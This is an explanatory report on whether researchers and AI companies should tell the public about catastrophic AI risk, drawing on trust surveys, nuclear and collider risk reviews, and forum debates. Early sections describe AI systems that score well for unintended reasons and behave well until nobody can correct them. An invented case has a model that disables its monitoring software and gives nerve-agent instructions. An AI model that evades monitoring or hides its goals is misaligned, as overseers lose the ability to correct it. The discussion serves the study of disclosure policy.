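# Whether to tell the public about catastrophic AI risk, and what secrecy does to trust in science

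## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People who take that possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is and when it might happen. Since at least 2010 they have also disagreed about whether to tell the public. On the delay view, public discussion should wait until researchers have solved the technical safety problems or come close. On the selective view, only some audiences should hear about the risk, or only some facts should become public. On the candour view, anyone who believes the risk is serious should say so publicly, plainly and now.

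Harm on that scale could come from deliberate misuse, such as using a capable system to design a pathogen, but most of the dispute concerns systems that act against their makers' wishes. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on a vast number of examples and tasks, score its output, and adjust its internal numbers so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. The scoring covers only what the system does under test, and a system can score well for reasons its makers never intended, much as a pupil can pass an exam by learning what the examiner likes.

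This is only a nuisance while people can check the work. Those who fear a catastrophe argue that it becomes dangerous once the system is more capable than its checkers. People could then no longer tell good work from work that only looks good, and a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to behave well until nobody could correct it. "The technical problems" are therefore ensuring that a system more capable than people reliably does what its makers intend, and knowing that this has succeeded before depending on the system. There is no generally accepted solution. Some AI researchers doubt that systems will ever acquire such goals, or expect engineers to find and fix the faults as they appear.

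### Four ways of holding back

Arguments about secrecy and AI often fail to distinguish between kinds of conduct that deserve different judgements. An invented case helps to show the differences. A researcher who tests models at an AI company privately puts the chance that AI will escape human control at one in five. Her tests have shown that the company's newest model gives instructions for making a nerve agent when asked a certain series of questions, and that in a few trial runs it switched off the software that was monitoring it.

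At a family dinner, nobody asks an AI researcher about her work, and she talks about the garden without volunteering her view of the risk. A week later a journalist asks her directly whether she worries about losing control of AI, and she replies that the field has "some challenges to work through". This time she has softened her view, because her answer will lead the listener to assume a much lower probability than the one she has in mind.

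She then publishes a paper reporting that the model will give out the nerve agent instructions. She leaves out the questions that produce them, which is withholding dangerous technical detail. Readers learn that the danger exists and how serious it is, but a would-be poisoner learns very little. Finally, a hospital about to buy the model asks the company whether testing found any problem with monitoring. The company has her report on file but answers that the model passed, which is concealing a known danger.

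In this report, concealment means knowingly keeping from people information they would want. The company would be concealing information even if the hospital had never asked for it, but not if nobody had yet run the tests, although one might blame it for that too. The line between concealment and not volunteering a view is less clear than the example suggests. Her relatives might well want to know about the one-in-five figure, and withholding it from a parliamentary committee she was advising would look much worse than withholding it at dinner. Still, an argument that excuses her silence at dinner does not excuse the company's silence towards the hospital.

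The relatives may feel deceived when they find out what she thought all along, whether or not she had a duty to tell them. Perceived concealment is an audience's belief that somebody kept something from it. It can arise from any of the four kinds of conduct, or without any of them.

### From a forum quarrel to public letters

An early quarrel over the harm that speaking publicly could do took place in 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning whose members took a strong interest in the future of AI. Many of them followed the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), written by a graduate student in pure mathematics, argued that the institute's way of talking was making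 the danger worse.

The reasoning was that people who heard a claim they found incredible would think less of the speaker, and then of the cause they associated with him. Others who had never heard the claim would then avoid the subject for fear of being taken for cranks. If enough people disbelieved a speaker, he could in this way increase the risk he warned about, whether or not he was right. The student reported that most of the able people he had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and advised donors to withhold their money until the institute made its staff more careful.

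The student wanted more people to think about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), so he was not arguing for silence. The remark he quoted from Yudkowsky was about who would take over "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit Yudkowsky, not about AI. The student complained that listeners could not check Yudkowsky's claim to such importance and would put it down to status-seeking. He based this on his acquaintances, not on any measurement.

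In the replies to the post, the student reported that Carl Shulman thought the institute's net effect on interest in existential risk was still positive. One commenter had watched Yudkowsky's recorded debates expecting him to back away from his odder views, and had come to trust him because he did not. Another wrote that he thought the institute significantly less likely to succeed because Yudkowsky had recently deleted a member's post from the forum. A newcomer asked why laypeople's awareness mattered if a small circle of specialists would have to solve the problem anyway. The reply was that funding agencies, legislators, investors, military decision-makers and young people choosing careers could all matter. In 2014 the student added a note to the post saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative, that the concerns were legitimate but less weighty than he had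 thought, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was by then.

In 2010 hardly anyone was listening to the people who disagreed about this, but that changed in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable systems, signed it. A staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026 and is relevant to whether insiders could have kept silent in any case.

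Once the heads of the AI companies had signed a statement that used the word "extinction", nobody could make the subject private again. Whether or not silence would have been better, the dispute is now about particular disclosures: whether a company should publish a test in which its model misbehaved, whether a researcher should state her probability of disaster, and whether a firm should report an incident before it understands the cause.

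If one expert withholds her forecast, the public still has the judgements of other experts. But perhaps only the company knows about an incident that happened inside it, so if it stays silent, outsiders may have no other way to find out.

### What researchers measure when they measure trust

Much of the disagreement over what to release comes from different predictions about trust. Some people predict that frightening or embarrassing news will make the public stop listening to scientists, while others predict that the public will stop listening when it discovers that information was withheld. Testing either prediction requires knowing what trust is and how much of it the public has now.

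Trust is an audience's willingness to rely on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it. A well-kept secret may leave trust intact while making it less deserved. Lupia, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*, reject the assumption that society would be better off with more uncritical trust in scientists, because science itself depends on organised scepticism. RAND's *Examining public trust in science*, a review for the research charity Wellcome, distinguishes a lack of trust from distrust, which surveys often blur. People may lack trust simply because the subject does not interest them. Distrust is stronger and involves a belief that scientists may mislead, act in bad faith or fall short of the standards expected of them.

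Most researchers treat trust as a judgement about several qualities. The usual model, as *‘Follow the science’* describes it, covers ability, benevolence (concern for other people's interests) and integrity. Some researchers add openness. The largest recent survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), used all four. It put the same questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Twelve questions asked for ratings between two opposites, such as "very dishonest" and "very honest". The average across all twelve was 3.62 out of 5, and no country's average fell in the low range.

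| Quality | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Share giving a favourable answer to one of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists qualified to do high-impact research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists honest |
| Goodwill (benevolence) | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

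The public is more confident that scientists are competent than that they are candid or kind. The questions behind the low openness score include whether scientists accept feedback and heed other opinions, so the score can reflect a belief that scientists don't listen as well as a suspicion that they hide results. RAND lists transparency and responsiveness as separate qualities.

The survey's country rankings deserve less weight than the overall pattern. Cologna and colleagues found that the four-part structure held across countries, but their checks did not establish that a given score means the same thing in each. They also measured something close to acceptance, meaning willingness to do what a message recommends. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents the data, describes three separate questions on how far people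 would let scientific guidance influence choices such as those about lifestyle. People can think scientists are honest and still not follow their advice, so a warning about AI might leave trust unharmed without changing anyone's behaviour.

### Where trust stands

*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) provides the newest American baseline, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. In that survey, 77% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in scientists "to act in the public's best interests", down from 87% in April 2020 but up from 73% in October 2023. The wording is closest to the goodwill part of trust, so the figures are weaker evidence about trust in scientists' competence.

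Nearly all of the lasting fall occurred among Republicans, whose confidence dropped by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. It is now 65%, compared with 90% among Democrats. What scientists said or hid during the COVID-19 pandemic can be at most part of the explanation, because Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* records that confidence in all eight groups in its surveys, including journalists and business leaders, declined between 2020 and 2023.

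Trust in science looks steadier in the General Social Survey, which has measured Americans' confidence in the scientific community since 1973. The share with at least some confidence stayed above 80% through 2024, according to *the surprising truth about trust in science*, though the share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. More in Common's *Britain Talks Trust in Science* (2026) similarly describes broad trust in Britain, but with deepening social divides.

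The party gap in the United States is an example of politicisation, in which opinion on a question comes to follow party lines. In 41 of the 68 countries, however, Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and a person's place on the left–right scale.

The public trusts AI scientists less than scientists in general. In February 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked half of a national sample about scientists and the other half about scientists working on AI. Its *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024) reports that 55% agreed that scientists are trustworthy and 28% said the same of AI scientists. Neutral answers account for somewhat more of that gap (45% neither agreed nor disagreed about AI scientists, against 30% for scientists in general) than disagreement does (27% against 15%). In RAND's terms, a good part of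 the gap looks like missing trust rather than distrust. Respondents were more definite about consequences, with 59% agreeing that AI science creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones, against 35% for science in general.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found no significant change in the overall rating of AI science between February 2024 and February 2025. They also found that views of AI science were much less politicised than views of science in general. On a five-point scale, liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 on AI science in 2025, compared with 0.85 on science in general. Opinion may have changed since, and the questions did not separate university researchers from company staff, so the answers are a poor guide to trust in AI firms.

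Between 22 and 28 February 2023, the Annenberg centre asked 1,638 American adults what is more likely to happen when a study's finding runs counter to the interests of the organisation running it. Lupia and colleagues report that 70% chose the answer that scientists will not publish the finding. Yet 84% of the same sample were very or somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their field, so at least half of the respondents must have held both opinions. The question allowed only two answers. It also named no organisation, so some people may have had a drug company in mind and others a university.

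In deciding whether to believe a finding, 84% of the same people thought it important that scientists disclose their funders, and 92% that scientists be open to changing their minds on new evidence. In an earlier survey, from 2019, 68% said it mattered whether scientists made their data and methods available (Jamieson, McNutt and colleagues, *Signaling the trustworthiness of science*). These answers show what people think influences them, which may differ from what actually does.

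The 70% figure has two possible implications for an AI company with an unwelcome test result. If people already expect organisations to bury such results, discovering that the company buried one may do it little harm, because this only confirms what they thought. But the same expectation could make a voluntary admission unusually persuasive, because people would not see it coming. The survey is consistent with either possibility, and distinguishing between them requires experiments that vary what people hear and when they hear it.

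## The case for delay until the technical problems are solved

Hardly anyone has defended the full case for delay in print. Publishing the argument would start the discussion its supporters want to postpone, so the view may have been more common than the published record suggests. Most of the arguments for it come from people who accepted one of its premises but recommended something milder than silence.

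Advocates of delay argue that only specialists can make advanced AI safe. The public can't help them and doesn't know what to demand of them, so a warning would frighten people without giving them anything useful to do, and nobody could withdraw it. It might also make the subject partisan or attract ambitious people to the technology. If the danger took decades to appear, the people who had warned of it would have lost their credibility by the time they needed it. Experts would also be less honest about the risk if they knew the public was reading. Once specialists have a solution, the public can hear about the danger and the remedy together.

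### Nobody knows what to ask for

In 2022 a LessWrong user asked why making the public aware of AI risk was not an obvious priority. The fullest answer came from a commenter who doubted that anyone had worked out how public awareness would help. If making AI safe means hitting a small target that researchers can't yet describe, the commenter argued, then public pressure, "a blunt tool", is very unlikely to push towards it. Even a call to "slow down" doesn't specify what should slow down, where or how.

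The commenter illustrated the problem with research grants. Suppose twenty people know enough to pick out promising safety projects, and they receive 200 applications, 20 of them promising. Publicity then brings in 2,000 applications, of which 40 are promising. The number of promising projects has doubled, but their share has fallen from one in ten to one in fifty. If the evaluators could read only 200 applications, chosen at random, they would expect to find four promising ones instead of twenty. Training more evaluators would help, but it would take time.

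But people can ask for time without knowing what the specialists should do with it. Residents below a cracked dam can demand that the operator stop filling the reservoir, even if none of them could repair the dam. The open letter of March 2023 made a similar demand, and it specified fairly exactly what to slow by naming GPT-4 as the threshold. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, posted in 2022, favored keeping parts of the subject from the public, but still argued that a vague warning should be enough to slow development and bring in regulation. Its example was the anger over AI-generated art, which could lead to partly effective rules even though the protesters were not thinking about the fate of humanity.

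The objection has more force against the details of a policy. The commenter feared rules that would keep companies' safety staff "ticking meaningless boxes", and a public that wants something done may not be able to tell such rules from useful ones. Still, the commenter thought that some broader communication was probably better than none, and that the best kind would be aimed at particular groups.

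### Fear with nothing to do about it

A warning may only frighten most listeners if nobody knows what to ask for. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, described a rough consensus in that movement that blunt public talk about AI would cause "social havoc". The writer thought stock markets might collapse and people might break laws because they believed the end was near and nothing mattered. The writer also worried that silence would keep people who could help solve the problem from ever hearing of it.

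No such havoc followed the May 2023 statement on extinction. That is weak evidence, because many readers may not have believed the statement, and a public that came to believe it might behave differently.

The more serious problem is the claim that listeners can do nothing. They can vote, give money, change careers or refuse a job, and the specialists may be wrong about which of these would help. People may also want to know about a danger they can't affect. A patient with an incurable illness can still use the diagnosis to decide how to spend the next year. Fear is a real harm, and some people would rather not know, but a warning is purely harmful only to listeners who have no use for the information and don't want it.

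### What nobody can take back

Telling the public about catastrophic AI risk can't be undone, so waiting while the facts are still coming in has value because it preserves the choice between speaking and staying silent. The commenter in the 2022 thread made this point about public awareness and gave politicisation as an obvious way that raising awareness could go wrong.

Another participant compared AI with American environmental policy. The Obama administration had great success in reducing mercury pollution, mostly out of public view, but little success with carbon dioxide, which had become a partisan issue. The reply was that this reverses cause and effect. No government can cut carbon dioxide without hurting many businesses and people, so the subject was bound to become public and contentious. Restrictions on AI would also threaten a great deal of money, which suggests that silence might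 only have postponed the political fight. Walter and colleagues found that AI science was still much less politicised than science in general in early 2025, at least in the United States.

The person who started the thread was happy for AI safety to become political, because politicised issues get money and research. Someone replied that the money would go to anything labelled "AI safety", whether or not the work had a chance of succeeding.

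Silence is not fully reversible either. While the specialists wait, companies build systems, legislatures pass laws and students choose careers, and nobody can go back and inform those decisions. The first public warning was also less important than advocates of delay assume. A participant from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that publicises the danger, pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and others had been warning the public for years with little effect. One more article was therefore unlikely to do much harm or much good.

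### Drawing in the wrong people

Anyone who explains why AI could be catastrophic has to explain why it could be powerful, and a listener may be convinced only of the power. This is an attention hazard, which is harm caused by drawing attention to a danger or a possibility, even when no secret details get out.

The commenter in the 2022 thread used John Carmack, the programmer who created the video game *Doom*, as a cautionary example. The commenter wrote that someone might try to recruit Carmack to safety work but only interest him enough to start a company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Carmack was already working on AGI by then. As the commenter understood it, Carmack thought safety work should wait until it was clearer what an AGI system would look like.

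The history does not fit the argument well, however. Another participant, citing an interview, reported that Carmack had become interested in AI about four years earlier, when Sam Altman tried to recruit him to OpenAI. On that account, his interest came from contact with a company building AI rather than from a safety warning.

*Accurate Models of AI Risk* gives a more elaborate version of the worry. It defines an "exfohazard" as information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it. If researchers found a reliable way to make an AI system pursue whatever goal its makers choose, whoever controlled the system could permanently impose their values on everyone else. The writer does not trust governments, the wealthy or the general public to choose the goal, and thinks some of the results would be worse than extinction. On this view, none of these groups should learn enough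 to ask whose preferences the system will serve, because they might decide it should serve theirs.

This reasoning fits the delay view badly, because the hazard grows once researchers solve the technical problem. Before then, a dictator who builds a very capable system risks losing control of it like anyone else, but afterwards he can use it to get what he wants. Anyone who accepts this reasoning would have to keep quiet long after the delay view would let people speak.

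Readers of the post rejected the idea that anyone could safely be left in charge. One called "I wouldn't abuse power" an old lie that people evolved to believe about themselves. Another wrote that the task was to prevent anyone from holding total control, even for a moment. A simpler reply, from the 2022 thread, was that the profit motive for building AI was already massive, so warnings could add little to it. This reply is more convincing for 2022 than for 2010, when far fewer people had heard of the subject and a single enthusiast might have made more difference.

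### The cost of a false alarm

In 2023, soon after the public letters, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, wrote that he feared the campaign to raise awareness might have been "too successful too soon". He thought that AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, while the media coverage gave an impression of great urgency.

He asked readers to imagine 2028 with no catastrophe. People would be enjoying the benefits of AI and suffering the more ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted. The alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly, and politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be embarrassed. Yet the period of greatest danger would only be starting, and it would be harder than before to get governments to act.

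If people warn of a catastrophe and it doesn't happen, how much credibility they should lose depends on how likely they said it was. Suppose a listener thinks the people giving the warning are equally likely to understand a real danger or to be alarmists describing one that doesn't exist. If they gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, five years without one should lower the listener's confidence in them from 50% to about 47%. If they gave a 90% chance, it should fall to about 9%. Few listeners calculate this way, though, and some will have heard "soon" whatever the speaker said.

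Ó hÉigeartaigh's own remedy was for people to word the warning better. He wanted them to say that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and that it may well take more than a decade, but that discussion has to start now because the danger could come sooner and because early choices have lasting effects. He also advised them not to antagonise the AI ethics researchers, who he thought were quite likely to look right in five years. He did not think seeking wide awareness so early had been wrong, and he allowed that it might turn out to be necessary.

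The best reply came from a reader who expected AI to be doing impressive things in 2033 even if the dangerous systems were twenty or thirty years off. The reader argued that few people would think the warnings had been foolish if the technology was obviously advancing. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument. Someone else answered that the warnings would look foolish precisely because AI products had been useful and had done no large-scale harm. Neither prediction can be tested yet, because 2028 has not arrived.

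### Whether honest risk analysis needs privacy

Yudkowsky's argument was about experts rather than the public. He published it on 19 June 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, a later notice inviting LessWrong readers to discuss the post again. He compared two studies of whether physicists might accidentally destroy the world: LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the published safety review of a particle accelerator.

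He thought the bomb scientists had wanted to know the answer, and that the accelerator review was public relations. Scientists, he wrote, could no longer admit "a single particle of uncertain danger" if they wanted to keep their funding, an explanation that readers quoted back to him in the comment thread *History is always for someone and for some purpose*. He thought a fair assessment would require a classified project, a paper written only for scientists, and a fifty-year wait before the public saw it.

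Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates LA-602 to 1946, though it is often taken for a wartime document. The article describes it as a summary of the calculations by three scientists from the wartime bomb project. By 1946 the first atomic bombs had exploded without igniting the air, but it was still an open question whether hydrogen bombs, which nobody had yet built, could do so.

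The scientists compared how fast nuclear reactions would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy. When nitrogen nuclei in very hot air react, they release energy, which could heat the neighbouring air and keep the reaction going. But the hot electrons also radiate energy away, and if the air always loses energy faster than the reactions supply it, the burning dies out. Much of the physics was uncertain, so the scientists deliberately overestimated the danger. In one set of calculations, for instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch.

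Losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, and they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they called it disquieting that the margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and wrote that more work was highly desirable. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they gave no figure for the risk and no results that anyone could use to calculate one.

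In a 1959 magazine interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent later asked Hans Bethe, a senior physicist on the project, about the figure. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. So the magazine's readers got an unfounded number, even though the secret work had given insiders sound physics.

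The accelerator was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed in print whether its collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. He called such a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records that his comments set off a surge of media inquiries. On 19 July the laboratory's director, John Marburger, announced that responsible scientists had found "no chance" of disaster, as Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* reported. He had appointed a committee that month to examine the question, and it did not finish until the end of September.

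Wilczek was one of its four members. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post quoted a remark that he was there "to pay the wages of his sin", because his letter had started the affair. One concluded that a practising scientist who admits a risk is possible will suffer for it. This episode is the best support for Yudkowsky's argument, since Wilczek had mentioned the danger only to dismiss it.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), the committee's report, was more than public relations, however. It set out technical arguments on black holes, on the collapse of empty space into a different state and on strangelets. Much of its case about strangelets rested on the Moon's survival. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon's surface for about five billion years, causing roughly 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei at relevant energies. RHIC would produce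 about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If the collider were likely to make even one dangerous strangelet, the collisions on the Moon should already have made around 10¹⁷ of them.

They also explained how this argument could fail. The Moon's survival would prove nothing if collisions produced strangelets only under certain unlikely conditions, so for that case they relied on how rarely stars explode. They admitted that nobody had studied the consequences of strangelets in detail. But Marburger had asked them to collect the arguments about the safety of each scenario, and they concluded there was no reason to delay the machine. Brookhaven National Laboratory then used their report in *Black Holes at RHIC?* to tell the public why its concerns were "unfounded".

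Two documents can't show that secrecy made the difference. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that LA-602 could mention remaining risks because a military project would get its money regardless. Another noted that its assessors were not committed to seeing the tests go ahead, whereas particle physicists had worked for years to get their accelerators approved and built. On either explanation, the difference depended on whether the assessors had something to lose, and a classified assessment by people with a stake in the project would be no more reliable than a published one.

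In the 1970s, some physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California considered whether collisions in an accelerator called the Bevalac might create an abnormal form of nuclear matter that would grow until it consumed the Earth. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) describes a committee that met in private and produced a one-page report in May 1979. The laboratory had by then been running experiments with light nuclei for about five years, and it moved on to heavy nuclei based on that report.

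Few physicists saw the report. When Kapusta asked the director's office for a copy, the staff searched but found no official record of it. Nobody seriously believed the disaster would happen, so a page may have been enough. Still, these scientists had the privacy that Yudkowsky recommended and wrote nothing resembling LA-602.

Kent could find a mistake in the RHIC review because it was public. The committee (Busza and colleagues) had said that some of its upper limits on the risk left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them allowed a chance of about one in 10,000 that the machine would destroy the Earth. After Kent objected, the committee removed the reassuring descriptions and refined its calculations, which lowered that limit to about one in 100,000. Kent calculated that, with some six billion people alive, even the lower limit was compatible with an expected 60,000 deaths.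 These limits are ceilings on the risk, not estimates of it, and the committee maintained throughout that theory alone ruled out a catastrophe.

The correction reached other physicists but not the public. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation or publicise the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version. Kent shared some of Yudkowsky's suspicion, writing that people could reasonably see such reviews as public relations. But his remedy was quite different. He wanted agreement in advance on how much risk is acceptable, research well before the experiment, and debate that included experts with no stake in it.

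An AI company that assesses its own model is in a similar position to Brookhaven. Its staff may need somewhere to discuss a bad result before they understand it, which is a reason for private drafts and candid internal meetings. But that doesn't mean the public should hear nothing about the danger. Yudkowsky's post was about how to get an honest technical assessment.

### What the view takes for granted

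Even if all these premises were true, delay would be the right policy only if a small group could solve the technical problems without outside help, had enough time to do so, and could rely on everyone involved to keep silent.

*Accurate Models of AI Risk* says with unusual openness that its writer thought the final decisions should belong to a few "philosophically-erudite, altruistically-minded people", probably drawn from the writer's own community, and disliked how this sounded. But such a group would need money, recruits, computing power and access to the most capable systems. Other people control most of these, and the group would have to explain the danger to at least some of those people. It would also have to judge for itself when the problem was solved, with no outsider able to check, and the Berkeley committee is not an encouraging precedent.

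It is easy to underestimate the risk of waiting too long. If there were a 10% chance each year that a system nobody can correct would arrive, someone who planned to speak in five years would have about a 41% chance of speaking too late. The false-alarm argument also depends on timing, because an early warning looks foolish only if the danger is slow to appear. Both considerations favor delay more if the danger is further off. Nobody knows how far off it is, so anyone who chooses delay is relying on an uncertain forecast.

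Anyone who knows about the danger and disagrees with keeping it secret can reveal it. The public may then learn of the danger and the secrecy at the same time, which could damage trust more than an early warning would have.

### What has lapsed since 2023

The public letters have already raised awareness, so the fact that this cannot be undone is no longer a reason to wait. The attention hazard has mostly passed too, at least for the general claim that AI could be decisive. It still applies to particular facts, such as an unpublished method for making a model more capable or defeating its safeguards.

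The argument about false alarms matters more now, because the people who gave the warning have a record to protect and can still make it worse by naming dates they can't defend. The complaint that pressure is blunt applies to every proposed rule. A company that publishes a risk assessment has the same reasons to reassure its readers as Brookhaven did, whether or not the wider public knows about the danger.

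None of this amounts to a case for general silence, and the people who made the arguments did not treat it as one. The consensus that the Effective Altruism Forum writer described comes closest, but that account is second-hand. Yudkowsky himself has since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book as claiming that life on Earth will end if the leading AI companies succeed in what they are trying to build.

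## The case for telling selected audiences or selected facts

Some people who favor selective disclosure would limit the audience. They would brief officials and experts, avoid mass campaigns, and publicly ask only for measures that a legislature might pass, because they fear that people would stop listening to them if their claims sounded extreme. Others would tell everyone that the danger exists and how serious it looks, but withhold technical details that could speed up AI development or help someone misuse AI.

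### Briefing the people who decide

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, the users habryka and OliviaJ tried to work out which kinds of reticence they could defend. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to colleagues who kept quiet about their worst fears. She had heard second-hand of at least one person whose Congressional office took them less seriously after they brought up existential risk. Other staffers had told her the subject would be poorly received, though they gave no specific evidence.

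She also found the subject slow to explain, because it takes many steps to get from a system that might escape human control to a particular policy proposal. She was often tempted to mention her real motive briefly and then move to whatever was closest to the policy "and still true". Usually that meant terrorists or foreign adversaries misusing AI, or the help AI might soon give with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

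Another participant in that year's arguments, who had talked to policy staff while evaluating a grant, described how one bad meeting could spoil later ones. In this account, some enthusiastic newcomers present an AI licensing scheme to Congressional staff but clearly have no idea what could pass. The staff are polite and laugh about it afterwards. When an established think tank brings a similar scheme six months later, the staff already associate it with people who wasted their time. Officials can't read every report, so they judge an idea partly by who else supports it.

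In this example, the newcomers' ignorance, rather than the message, put the staff off. That is a good reason to send experienced people to the meeting, but not to soften the message.

The evidence that speaking plainly reduces access is weak, and some evidence points the other way. Politico ran two articles portraying people with ties to effective altruism as an unaccountable power in Washington AI policy. Many of those people had avoided mentioning the connection. After it became public, OliviaJ's impression was that the exposure had so far hindered their work "very little". The risk of speaking plainly may also have changed over time. In habryka's account, policy specialists spent about five years urging others to say less about existential risk in public, and policy changed only after people ignored that advice in 2023. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT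 without the backlash the specialists feared, and habryka conceded that this might be right.

OliviaJ also worried that the cautious approach misled officials. If advocates talk mostly about terrorists, officials get a false idea of what the advocates think is important. A speaker who calls for balancing innovation and safety also doesn't sound like someone who thinks everyone might die, and she suspected that officials who heard only this would never consider the drastic measures she thought might be necessary.

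Advocates can choose a small audience and still tell it everything. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the audience that matters is roughly 100 to 1,000 people, whose beliefs will decide how much political will there is. Its writer wants those people to recognise the problem, which they can't do if the advocates who meet them talk about something else. According to an advocate with experience of European institutions, about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed in existential risk approached the right audience with a jointly signed document that named no risk at all.

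### Which silences its defenders accept

The dialogue was a response to a post by Conjecture, an AI safety company, that accused much of the field of lying about how dangerous it thought AI development was. OliviaJ went through what people in AI policy do and judged each practice.

| Conduct | OliviaJ's view |
|---|---|
| Saying there is "some chance" of catastrophe while thinking it overwhelmingly likely | Dislikes it |
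| Playing down one's ties to effective altruism | Dislikes it |
| Asking everyone to avoid the media in case they discredit the subject | Dislikes it |
| Asking everyone to keep quiet in case governments respond by speeding up AI | Unsure, leans towards approving |
| Not raising existential risk in a meeting where it would need too much explaining | Unsure, leans towards accepting |
| Not mentioning one's ties, but answering honestly if asked | Accepts it |

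She is more tolerant of people who leave something out than of people who give a false impression, and she dislikes most attempts to make others keep quiet. Such attempts matter because several people who each have a decent reason for reticence can together mislead an entire government. The participant who described the spoiled meetings made the same point, arguing that if every adviser says only what already sounds respectable, the range of respectable views never changes, and a claim that would seem normal coming from fifty experts still sounds eccentric coming from one.

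Several people who replied to Conjecture's post agreed with much of it but objected to its accusation of lying. One man didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he tried to answer honestly when asked, and often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly, though he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another objected that the post was wrong to say many people privately saw more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless progress stopped. He thought a regulator that enforced safety standards, and halted development where necessary, could bring the risk below 5%.

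One writer argued in a third reply that experts should say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but had no duty to endorse a general pause if they thought it was bad policy. In the writer's view, scientists had helped the climate cause by saying that climate change was real, and pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it. This is a reasonable defence of asking for modest measures, but it doesn't excuse being vague about the danger, and the writer did not intend it to.

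Almost everyone agreed that people have to stop holding back when asked a direct question, but they disagreed about what counts as an honest answer. At a Senate hearing, the chair asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny replied "I don't know", called it a really difficult question, and recommended outside tests and audits, as well as controls on where large amounts of computing power go. In the dialogue, habryka said this looked like an attempt to obscure what Matheny believed. Another commenter thought calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch. Nobody in these exchanges produced a private estimate of Matheny's that contradicted his answer. An expert can honestly have no number to give, but a listener can't tell that expert from one who has a number and prefers not to state it.

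Another worry was that outsiders would discover the reticence. The collapse of FTX, a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading supporter of effective altruism, had given the public good reason to ask who was connected to whom. If people in government then found that a close-knit group had hidden its ties, habryka expected them to suspect everyone in it, because they could not tell who belonged. He thought trust lost this way would be extremely hard to rebuild.

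### Dangerous details

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition behind the second form of the selective view. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A false rumour is therefore not an information hazard, even if it does great damage.

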